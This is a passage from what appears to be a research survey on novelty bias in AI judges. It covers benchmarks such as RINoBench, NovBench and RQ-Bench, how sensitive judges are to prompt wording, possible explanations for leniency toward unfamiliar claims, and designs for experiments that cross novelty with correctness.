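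How much a judge should favour predictable wording depends on the task. Experts also favoured it in news summaries, so a judge's bias there is best measured by how far its preference exceeds theirs. In fiction, the professional writers studied by Saakyan and colleagues were somewhat more likely to find an expression creative if it was rare. A judge with no preference either way might therefore undervalue clarity in a summary and fresh language in a story.

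The wording of the question also matters, and its effect varies between models. Asking for the "more creative" story instead of the "better" one shifted OLMo-2's base judge towards predictable stories but Zephyr's SFT judge towards surprising ones. None of these studies asked judges which of two claims was more important. That question might be more likely to reveal a novelty bias, since people can find a surprising claim more interesting even when they think it is less likely to be true.

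## Can AI judges tell what is new?

AI judges can often distinguish ideas that reviewers praised as original from ones they dismissed as derivative. But their verdicts depend heavily on how the prompt is worded, and they tend to give credit to ideas that only look original, such as a loose combination of known methods or a narrow question nobody has bothered to ask.

Mistakes about what is new matter even when novelty is a fair criterion. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research proposals, 20 of them original, and its AI judge calls 70% of the original proposals novel, but also 40% of the rest. The judge will pass 14 original proposals and 32 unoriginal ones, so the laboratory could give novelty the right weight and still spend most of its money on old ideas. Researchers have tested for such mistakes by asking judges directly about novelty.

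### Marks that cluster in the middle

The simplest test compares a judge's marks with experts' marks. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, ran this test with RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers had given similar novelty ratings, then averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models each read a summary of an idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers (about 25 on average), then gave the idea a mark and a written justification.

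The models mostly gave 3s and 4s. Of the 277 ideas in the test set, 15 deserved a 1, and no model gave a 1 to any of them. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five marks. The F1 score for a mark combines how often a judge is right when it gives that mark with how many of the ideas deserving the mark receive it. The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, while choosing marks at random would score about 18.5.

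GPT-5's marks were off by 0.93 points on average. Random marks would have been much further off, but giving every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the test with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models again gave mostly 3s and 4s, and the best macro-F1 was 17.1. The smallest average errors were about 0.8, slightly less than the error from giving every idea a 3.

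These results show that the judges' marks are unreliable, but the judges may still be able to recognise novelty. A judge that marked every idea one point too high, except those already at 5, would have a macro-F1 of about 9 and an average error of 0.88, yet it would rank the ideas almost perfectly. The experts' marks are also imperfect. ICLR's reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, so a low mark could mean that an idea was new but unimportant.

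The written justifications matched the experts' more closely than the marks did. GPT-5 made about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Schopf and colleagues got more accurate marks by reading them from a model's internal activations, and they argue that models encode more information about an idea's novelty than their marks show. However, GPT-5 made many points that the reviewers hadn't. A judge that lists every similarity and difference it can find will include most of the reviewers' points even if it can't identify the ones that matter.

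*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also compared written assessments but found far less overlap. It collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, with their reviewers' comments on novelty. It gave models the passages of each introduction that described what was new and asked for an assessment. GPT-4o matched only 23% of the reviewers' points, and no model matched more than 27%.

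Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Schopf and Färber had another language model decide whether two arguments agreed, while Wu and colleagues required two sentences to pass a fixed threshold of textual similarity, which can miss a match when the same point is worded differently. In the main NovBench test, the models also saw only the authors' own claims and no earlier papers. A human expert who didn't know the field would struggle to judge novelty that way too.

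In NovBench, GPT-4o made fewer negative comments and more neutral ones than the human reviewers, which fits the finding that RINoBench's judges rarely called anything unoriginal. But SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, was more negative than the reviewers, so not all models are this lenient. Most of the papers in NovBench had been accepted, so it provides little evidence about how models treat clearly unoriginal work.

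### Research questions that experts found obvious

A judge comparing two items doesn't have to decide where to set the marks on a scoring scale. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions in this way. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions addressed in 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and proposed five questions of their own.

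Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and whether they addressed a gap in the earlier work. They scored each question alone, then scored the five generated questions and the authors' question together. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' question in 27% of cases when they scored questions alone, and in 49% when they scored them together.

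Two experts then compared 50 of the authors' questions with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only which question was less obvious.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

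One pair of questions started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The authors asked how to build AlphaZero's kind of search into language model training, so that the models get feedback on each step of their reasoning. GPT-5.5 asked how to modify AlphaZero to play well under a particular rule of shogi. Both experts preferred the authors' question, but both AI judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

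GPT-5.5's question has probably never been asked, but anyone who knew the rule could have thought of it. Adding enough detail will make almost any question new. The judges' scoring guide may have contributed to the mistake, because it gave full marks for originality to any framing that didn't appear in the earlier paper. Under the same guide, obvious next steps should get no marks for non-obviousness, but the judges evidently didn't see this question as one.

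### Five chances against one

The design partly explains the gap between the experts and the AI judges. The judges scored the authors' question together with five generated ones, and counted as preferring a generated question if any of the five beat the authors'. A judge that ranked all six at random would do so 83% of the time (five times in six). Across the whole benchmark, Gemini preferred one of GPT-5.5's questions in 79% of cases, which is less than chance and so doesn't show a preference for generated questions.

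The same problem affects the rise from 27% to 49%. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that comparing questions side by side amplifies the judges' preference for generated ones. But side-by-side scoring also produced fewer ties, and if a judge broke the ties at random, the side with five entries would win most of them.

The experts saw only one generated question per pair, so an expert choosing at random would have picked it about half the time. The first expert preferred the authors' question 39 times to 7, which is far too lopsided to be chance. The second preferred it 28 times to 19, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence against the AI judges therefore comes mainly from one expert, though the second leaned the same way.

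The experts also disagreed with each other about individual pairs. They gave the same verdict on 60% of them, against about 49% expected by chance given how often each expert chose each side. The two AI judges matched on 52%, against 47% by chance. Experts and AI judges matched on 22% to 40%, against 19% to 36% by chance, so an AI judge's verdict on a pair was almost no help in predicting an expert's.

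The second weakness is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, not the authors, wrote the "authors' questions", reconstructing them from the finished papers. Gemini then approved 98% of them as questions the papers addressed, and people approved all 50 that they checked. This confirms that the questions fit the papers, but Gemini wrote them knowing what the research had achieved. The papers were also among the most cited in their fields, so the references came from unusually successful research.

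GPT-5.5 had no such help. It was also told to base every question on a gap in the papers it had read and not to bring in outside themes. The question about AlphaZero and language models would have broken that rule, since the AlphaZero paper is about board games. Experts may have preferred the authors' questions partly because GPT-5.5 had to stay close to its sources.

### What changed when judges scored narrowness

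The experts complained that many generated questions were too closely tied to the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the AI judges to score how far each question depended on a particular paper's method, data or results. Gemini scored the authors' question as less dependent in 82% of the same 50 pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. The judges could recognise narrowness when asked about it, even though they had given it little weight in judging non-obviousness.

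The researchers also report that these narrowness verdicts agree strongly with the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness. The judges' choices matched the first expert's in 72% and 76% of pairs, and the second's in 46% and 50%. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched the first expert in 78% of pairs and the second in 56%. Scoring narrowness led the judges to favor the authors' questions overall, as the experts did, but it didn't help predict which generated questions the experts would like.

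The researchers also tried to get broader questions by removing the restrictive instructions and having Gemini 3.1 Pro write a new set. When Gemini also judged the questions, their score for dependence on the earlier papers fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. But Gemini's marks also fell from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. Gemini had apparently been giving higher marks for the detail that made the earlier questions narrow.

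The experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs, so the restrictive instructions can't fully explain their preference. The AI judges were less one-sided this time. Gemini chose the generated question 25 times and the authors' question 11 times, and DeepSeek was almost evenly split, at 20 to 19.

### The same ideas, judged with different prompts

A judge that recognises novelty should give much the same verdict when someone rewords the question. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested this in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) with six judges from the Claude and GPT-5 families, changing one feature of the set-up at a time.

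The novelty labels came from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A language model extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or denied that a paper was original, and an annotator who checked 50 of these agreed with the model on 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. A paper counted as less novel if the reverse was true on every point. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, each presented as an abstract with the experimental results removed.

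With the standard prompt, the judges picked the novel idea in 74% to 84% of pairs. This is the best evidence that AI judges can recognise originality, but the novel papers also had high overall ratings and the others had low ones, so a judge that chose the more promising paper would also do well.

The researchers then replaced the less novel papers with ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and told to generate a novel idea. They assumed each idea was less novel than the highly rated paper it was paired with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of either idea. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong. One of the generated ideas, "Spectrum Learning", was to treat supervision in machine learning as a continuous spectrum. The professor called it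 a "generic and vague combination of standard things".

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the verdicts on these pairs. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another just asked which idea was novel. The table shows GPT-5.4's verdicts on the same 154 pairs, calculated from its published accuracy with and without half credit for ties.

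| Prompt | Chose the human idea | Chose the generated idea | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which idea did reviewers judge novel? | 144 | 6 | 4 |
| Which idea is novel? | 63 | 76 | 15 |

Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 40.9%, and the verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs. On pairs of human ideas, switching between these two prompts produced a shift of 21 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 7 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was more sensitive on pairs with an AI-generated idea. Testing a judge on human papers can therefore be misleading about how it will treat AI-written ideas.

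This instability would remain even if the labels were wrong. If a judge chooses one idea under the first prompt and the other under the second, at least one of its choices is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. If every label were wrong, and the generated idea were the more novel one in every pair, GPT-5.4 would have been right on 6 pairs with the first prompt and 76 with the second, still a difference of 45 points.

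The two prompts arguably ask different things, since reviewers can be wrong about what is novel. That could explain a few of the changed verdicts, but probably not more than half of them. The labels do matter for deciding which prompt is better, but the high score against them is less impressive than it looks. The prompt that mentioned reviewers improved all six judges' accuracy over the standard prompt when one idea was AI-written, but made almost no difference when people had written both. The judges may have been identifying which abstract looked like an accepted paper, which is easier than identifying which idea is new.

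The researchers tried to rule out differences in style by rewriting every idea as a short research plan. GPT-5.4 then chose the human idea in 90% of pairs when the prompt mentioned reviewers and in 22% when it didn't. Style therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a judge could still infer a plan's source from how specific or vague it was.

### Removing the warning against trivial novelty

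The standard prompt instructed judges not to give credit for haphazard combinations of existing methods, not to imagine better versions of an idea, and not to assume that a new method is more novel than a new analysis. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted all three instructions, every judge's accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points on pairs with a generated idea, counting ties as half right. Accuracy hardly changed on pairs of human ideas.

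This suggests that the generated ideas were often combinations of the kind the warning described, and that judges gave them credit unless told not to. The test can't show how much of the effect came from that warning, because the researchers removed the other two instructions at the same time.

The warning can correct one judge but make another too harsh. When judges assessed ideas one at a time, removing the three instructions improved three of the six judges on the set with generated ideas. One of the three, GPT-5.4, had been too strict, rejecting many of the ideas that reviewers found novel.

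People who compare two systems for generating ideas face the same instability, usually with no labels to check against. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, it preferred the stronger model's idea in 38% of pairs with the standard prompt and 67% with the prompt that mentioned reviewers. A developer could make a new system look much more original by choosing the second prompt.

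### More reading and more thinking

When Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges the abstracts of five related papers, only some judges improved, and the largest gain in pairwise accuracy was 16 points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, most models' assessments followed the authors' claims less closely when the models were given retrieved papers. That isn't necessarily a fault, because human reviewers followed the claims less closely than most of the models did.

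To see how retrieval could hurt, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had consistently been right without the abstracts and consistently wrong with them. In five, it rejected an idea that reviewers had found novel. Sometimes it found one paper with a similar headline and treated the rest of the idea as a small addition. Other times it matched each part of the idea to a different paper and concluded that the combination was obvious.

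In the other five, it accepted a generated idea that it had previously recognised as a mixture of known parts. It concluded that the idea was new because none of the five abstracts contained all of it. The prompt encouraged this, since its question was about novelty relative to the papers provided. But five abstracts are a tiny sample of the literature, so an idea's absence from them is very weak evidence that it is new.

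A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the six judges, had unlimited web searches and a large reasoning budget, but achieved a macro-F1 of only 78 on ideas assessed one at a time. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. Two systems built to check novelty, which run their own literature searches, did worse than the cheapest ordinary judge based on the same model.

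Longer reasoning made little difference either. Switching from high to low reasoning effort reduced no judge's score by more than 7 points, and some judges improved.

Searching may still be useful despite these results. The researchers excluded everything published in the six months or so before ICLR's deadline to keep judges from finding the paper under review. Machine learning moves so quickly that this could hide the most relevant earlier work. The results do suggest that finding similar papers isn't enough, because the judge must then decide whether the differences amount to a real contribution.

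### Old work in new words

The studies above compared AI judges with human reviewers and experts, but people can also mistake old ideas for new ones. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human-written ones. Gupta and Pruthi used much the same system to generate 36 new proposals, and added 14 AI-written proposals and papers that other researchers had published as showcase examples.

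They then asked 13 experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. A score of 5 meant that the proposed method matched the method in one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. The researchers emailed the suspected sources' authors to check every score of 4 or 5.

The source authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. Including cases where the authors couldn't be reached, the total was 18, or 36%. Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 showpieces.

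The proposals that scored 5 had already passed an automatic check. A language model searched a database of academic papers, picked out the ten most similar to the proposal, and compared the proposal with each. The check rejected only about 1% of proposals. It could have failed because the search missed the source, or because the search found it but the model didn't detect the similarity.

We can't tell from this study whether AI-written proposals reuse more earlier work than human ones, because the experts didn't search for the sources of any human proposals. The experts were told to assume plagiarism, so they may have interpreted similarities harshly. Much good research combines two or three earlier methods, so some of the proposals that scored 4 might have been acceptable if they had cited their sources. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The proposals came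 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the rate may differ for current models.

Even so, the study shows how much a novelty rating can depend on whether the judge searches for earlier work. An expert who doesn't search can report only that a proposal seems unfamiliar, which may be because it is new, because its source is obscure, or because it describes a known method in new terms. None of these studies tested whether the ideas would succeed in practice, so even an idea correctly judged to be new may not be good.

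## Why might a judge overrate what it does not know?

An AI judge might overrate unfamiliar content because it can't check it, because it gives its prompt more weight than what it learned in training, because it has learned from its training text that newer things are usually better, or because it has learned from human ratings to favor novelty. Experiments show that judges are less accurate on questions they can't answer themselves, and that models often accept a false claim when a passage supports it. But models often reject unfamiliar claims that come without support. The explanations based on training text and human ratings remain largely conjecture.

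### The judge cannot check the claim

A judge can mark down only the errors it notices. Suppose one reply makes two false statements about Earth's Moon, and another makes two about a minor moon of Neptune. The judge starts each reply at 10 and deducts two points per error. If it catches both errors about Earth's Moon and neither of the others, the replies score 6 and 10, although they are equally inaccurate. The judge would show a novelty bias even if it had no preference for novelty. If this explanation is right, unfamiliarity should help wrong answers more than right ones, and the advantage should disappear when the judge knows the subject.

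Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, studied how much a judge's own knowledge limits its verdicts when it has no answer key. They assume that it works out its own answer and approves a reply only if the two match. Suppose the judge finds the right answer with probability c and there are k possible answers. It will approve a right answer with probability c. It will approve a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

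½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

If the judge is only guessing, c is 1/k and the result is one half.

Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of five-option research mathematics problems, where guessing would solve 20%. For that score, the formula gives a 54% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. Chen and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, and the measured figure was 49%. On factual questions, Sonnet knew 56.7% of the answers and ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, against a limit of 78%. Four judges from other model families were also near or below chance on the mathematics and much better on the factual questions.

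*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models judged less accurately on requests where they had failed to fix a flawed answer themselves. But *S2J* (2025) reports that models often misjudge answers even to problems they can solve.

A judge can be inaccurate without overrating unfamiliar claims. The judge in Chen and colleagues' model would be too harsh on them. If it knew the answers to only 10% of a set of open-ended questions, it would approve 10% of the right answers and almost none of the wrong ones. A judge overrates unfamiliar claims only if it tends to accept what it can't check.

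Some judges accept most of what they see. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and two open models rated AI-written explanations of why a request had been denied. Asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. A true explanation outscored a false one only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The same judges were much better at telling whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, with GPT-6 Luna reaching 97%. The experiment doesn't show that ignorance caused their leniency about whether the reasons were true.

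*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) links leniency to ignorance more directly. Its judges looked for solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems beyond their ability, so most of the remaining errors were misses rather than false alarms. But strictness also varied between judges of similar ability. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of the same 300 solutions, Gemini 26.4% and Claude 25.8%.

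The same ignorance that is supposed to produce novelty bias can also produce the opposite, familiarity bias, in which a judge underrates what it does not know. *CREATE* (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to check statements about how people and things are connected. One of the model's most common errors was rejecting true statements about obscure people. For example, it treated a researcher's real doctoral student as a probable fabrication because it had no information about any public record of the student.

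### What makes an unchecked claim convincing

The difference may depend on whether the claim comes with support. The statements in *CREATE* were facts presented without any argument for them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, either alone or with an explanation supporting the answer.

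| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. It fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers made up for most of the loss from accepting more wrong ones.

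An explanation made judges more accepting only if it supported the particular answer. Generic text made them slightly less accepting, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges much less accepting. Persuasive language added nothing on average. Across 41 persuasion techniques, an explanation's use of rhetoric did not correlate with how far it misled the judges. Threats and dense information, at opposite ends of that scale, misled them about equally.

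This suggests that confidence and detail matter less than apparent relevance. Consistent with this, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that adding genuine references on an answer's general topic did not lead GPT-4o-mini to favor it. A judge might therefore favor an unfamiliar theory with a coherent argument, but not an unfamiliar name on its own. That is a guess from comparing different experiments, since Cai and colleagues did not vary how familiar the answers were.

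Their results also count against ignorance as the main cause. The judges could have checked the answers against the image, and persuasive explanations caused errors even on easy questions that the judges answered correctly on their own. BiasScope's rewrites did the most harm in mathematics, where one of its judges already made fewer errors than average. If judges relied on appearances only when they lacked knowledge, the harm should have been greatest in the subjects they found hardest.

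By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions.

### The prompt outweighs what the model learned

Many applications need a model to rely on documents that are newer or more specific than its training data. When a model that has learned to do this acts as a judge, it may also treat the claims in an answer as information to use instead of checking them. If so, it will probably accept a false claim even when it knows the right answer.

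Researchers have tested this mainly by having models answer questions. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models factual questions, then showed them text that contradicted their answers. The models mostly kept their answers when the researchers had only swapped a name in the text, as in one example that called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. They usually changed their answers when ChatGPT had written a coherent passage supporting the opposing answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time when it saw two passages that both contradicted that answer.

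Adding a single passage that supported GPT-4's answer changed this result. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time, and with two against it and one for it, 50.3% of the time. It kept its answers most often on popular subjects, about 80% of the time when the evidence was balanced.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in documents on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news to measure how the size of an error affects whether a model adopts it. GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time.

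Across the six subjects, models adopted a document's errors less often when the errors were less plausible. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of one drug as 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also about 1 to 4.5 points less likely to switch for each 10-point rise in the probability they gave their original answer. This dependence on confidence suggests that uncertainty and trust in the prompt together affect whether a model switches.

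In both studies the prompt told the models to use the text provided, so they switched answers partly because they were following instructions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) instead told models to answer only from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with it, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and only 33.7% when a plausible passage did. For a question about the origin of the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the gravity of Mars would be a plausible alternative and a dance party an implausible one.

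The fall to 33.7% shows that the passage strongly influenced GPT-5.2, but it doesn't mean that the model gave false answers two-thirds of the time. The questions had more than one acceptable answer, and the plausible passages supported one of the other acceptable answers. Switching to that answer went against the model's instructions, but it might have been justified.

*The Facade of Truth* (2026) used claims that were definitely false. GPT-5 recognised 95.3% of the hardest ones as misinformation when it saw no evidence for them, and 99.0% when it saw simple fabricated evidence. When the evidence had been refined over five rounds, it recognised only 24.6%. Weak evidence for a false claim can apparently serve as a warning, while well-made evidence is very persuasive.

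### Judges that hold on to what they know

A model acting as a judge often resists information in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference*, described earlier, replaced the correct reference answer with a false one and told judges to mark by the new reference. Judges that relied on the prompt should have done this easily, but GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was an unrelated answer of the same type. It fell only to 77.1% when the false reference was plausible.

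In half of these tests, the answer matched the false reference, so the judge should have accepted it. In the other half, the answer was true but didn't match, so the judge should have rejected it. A judge that ignored the reference would get every test wrong. One that accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to that, and *Judging Against the Reference* reports that accuracy fell most where judges should have accepted the false answer. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop in accuracy from 49 to 66 points, so the reasoning made it rely more on its own knowledge.

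Newer judges may follow references better. On the same science questions, GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges also seem to override references less often when the references are ordinary correct answers. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash and found that it had overridden the reference in one.

The form of the false information may explain why these results differ from those of the question-answering experiments. The false references in those experiments were bare answers, much like the swapped names that Xie and colleagues' models resisted, while the passages that changed models' answers were coherent arguments. In both kinds of experiment, models also resisted implausible contradictions more than plausible ones. A judge that behaved this way would reject the theory that a pulse of heat from the Earth's core causes the seasons, unless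 it was well argued.

Trust in the prompt also doesn't explain why an unfamiliar answer would win a pairwise comparison, as BiasScope's novelty bias requires. Both answers are in the prompt, so the judge has no reason to trust the unfamiliar one more. If it behaved as GPT-4 did with one passage on each side, it would usually choose the answer that agreed with its existing knowledge, which is familiarity bias. Trust in the prompt could still raise the score of an unfamiliar answer judged alone.

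### The judge has learned that newer is better

Advertisements, software announcements and research abstracts often present newness as a merit. In many fields newer products or findings are better on average, so a model trained to predict such text could learn to associate "new" with "good". It might then apply this association where it doesn't help, such as when judging a short story. If so, labelling the same work "new" should be enough to raise the model's rating of it, and the effect should be largest where the training text most often links newness with quality.

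The experiments with date labels support part of this, since the labels swayed judges even on fiction. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges also responded to labels about who wrote an answer, ranking experts above other people, people above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The preference for recent answers could therefore be one of several learned shortcuts for judging credibility.

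These experiments don't show where the shortcuts came from. The idea that they came from training text is a conjecture, and things are also praised in that text for being classic, traditional or time-tested. The rule also isn't universal, since Oh and colleagues' open-weight models favoured the earlier download date.

This explanation also barely covers unfamiliar content that has no label. A judge might recognise newness from words such as "innovative" or "unprecedented". It would then reward an old idea described in those words and overlook an original one described plainly.

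### The judge has inherited human tastes

Developers often train models on human ratings of their replies, so a model could learn to value novelty because its raters did. If so, the bias should be weak or absent before that training and stronger in models whose raters valued novelty more.

Measurements of raters' preferences mostly contradict this explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that raters prefer predictable wording when two replies are equally correct. A judge that inherited this preference would have familiarity bias, so human ratings explain that bias better than they explain novelty bias. *BiasScope* found the two biases equally often. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that judges' preferences for predictable or surprising stories changed little between stages of training, though their experiment could have missed modest changes.

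The claim that judges inherited a novelty bias from raters remains a conjecture, and the best available evidence on wording points against it. It could still hold for ideas. Raters might prefer an original proposal written in conventional prose, and an estimate based on how predictable the wording is can't detect that.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations could be right, because they mostly concern different kinds of novelty. Ignorance matters most for unfamiliar content, trust in the prompt for contradictions, and a learned rule for labels. Ratings could affect a judge's taste in both wording and ideas. For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would distinguish it from the others.

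| Explanation | What researchers have tested | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't check the claim | Its accuracy when it doesn't know the answer, but not whether its errors favour novelty | Unfamiliar wrong answers get extra credit only on questions the judge can't answer itself |
| The prompt outweighs memory | Mostly question answering, with contrary results from judges | Contradictory claims get extra credit even when the judge knows the answer, but lose it when a familiar answer appears beside them |
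| The judge learned that newer is better | The effect of labels, but not its origin | A base model already favours the label "new", and further training on text that praises older things reverses the preference |
| The judge inherited human tastes | Raters' preference for predictable wording, which points the other way | The preference for novelty appears only after training on ratings, and reversing those ratings reverses it |

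To test for ignorance, researchers must ask the judge each question before showing it any answers, since a subject obscure to people may be familiar to the model. To test base models, they could use Nik Khah and Bahreini's sentence-completion prompt and swap the labels between the answers. They would also need to give the finished model the same prompt, because otherwise the effect of a different prompt could be mistaken for an effect of training.

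## How can an experiment separate novelty from quality?

An experiment can separate novelty from quality by making the right answer novel in some comparisons and the wrong answer novel in others, then subtracting the effect of ordinary rewording. A judge with a novelty bias will pick either answer more often when it is novel. BiasScope rewrote only the wrong answers, so it couldn't distinguish a judge with this bias from one that preferred the better prose or just made more mistakes.

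### Choosing what to test

Before collecting verdicts, the researcher should decide which sense of "novel" to test and what to ask the judge. Verdicts are easiest to interpret when the question is "Which answer is more accurate?", because novelty should not affect the verdict. If the question is which answer is "better" or "more creative", the researcher first has to decide how much novelty should count.

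What the researcher changes depends on the kind of novelty being tested. To test labelled novelty, swapping the dates is enough. To test statistical surprise, the researcher rewords the answers. To test unfamiliarity, the researcher could replace a famous example with an obscure one that makes the same point. Originality is the hardest to manipulate without also changing quality, because a more original idea is a different idea and may be better or worse.

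The questions should have known correct answers, so that quality isn't a matter of taste. Some should also be hard for the judge. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, for judges that return probabilities, irrelevant cues changed 30% of the verdicts originally given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An experiment with only easy questions could therefore miss a bias that changes the verdict in close calls.

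### Crossing novelty with correctness

The researcher prepares three versions of each answer. The table shows possible versions for the question about the seasons in a test of novel wording.

| Version | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for part of the year. | Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, so it receives more heat at that time. |
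| Neutral rewrite | Because Earth's axis is tilted, sunlight falls more directly on each hemisphere for part of the year. | Earth receives more heat in summer because it is closer to the Sun at that time. |
| Novel version | Earth's axis slouches, so each hemisphere spends part of the year facing the Sun more squarely. | Earth sidles up to the Sun in summer, so it soaks up more heat at that time. |

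The judge first compares the two originals. It then compares the original right answer with each rewrite of the wrong one, and the original wrong answer with each rewrite of the right one. That makes five comparisons per question, and the judge should see each in both orders.

An experiment needs to add novelty to the better answer in some trials and to the worse answer in others, as a study of fake citations shows. When Lukassen and colleagues attached a fake citation to the worse answer, the accuracy of a typical judge that returned probabilities rose from 66% to 81%. When they attached one to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. These judges were marking down whichever answer had the citation, but a test that put citations only on worse answers would have made this look like better judgement. Similarly, a judge that marks down unusual wording would seem more accurate if only the wrong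 answers were novel.

Rewriting both answers doesn't separate a feature's effect from that of quality if both changes push the judge toward the same answer. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a model added a feature, such as an authoritative tone, to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A fall in the judge's accuracy then shows that the rewrites misled it, but not that it would also reward the feature in a correct answer.

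Crossing novelty with quality also helps distinguish novelty bias from confusion. Suppose novel wording makes any comparison harder, so a judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% whether the right or the wrong answer is novel. If a test used novel wording only in wrong answers, the judge would pick them 30% of the time instead of 20%, which would look like a ten-point bias towards novelty. In the crossed design, the judge picks the novel answer 30% of the time when it is wrong and 70% when it is right. The average is 50%, so there is no bias towards novelty.

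The same versions work for pointwise judging if the rewrites preserve an answer's facts and logic, a requirement *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) also sets. The judge would score all six versions separately, and the researcher would compare the scores of the novel versions with those of the neutral ones.

### Why the rewording needs its own control

A language model that rewrites an answer usually changes more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant if it had begun with a vowel, and vice versa. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked.

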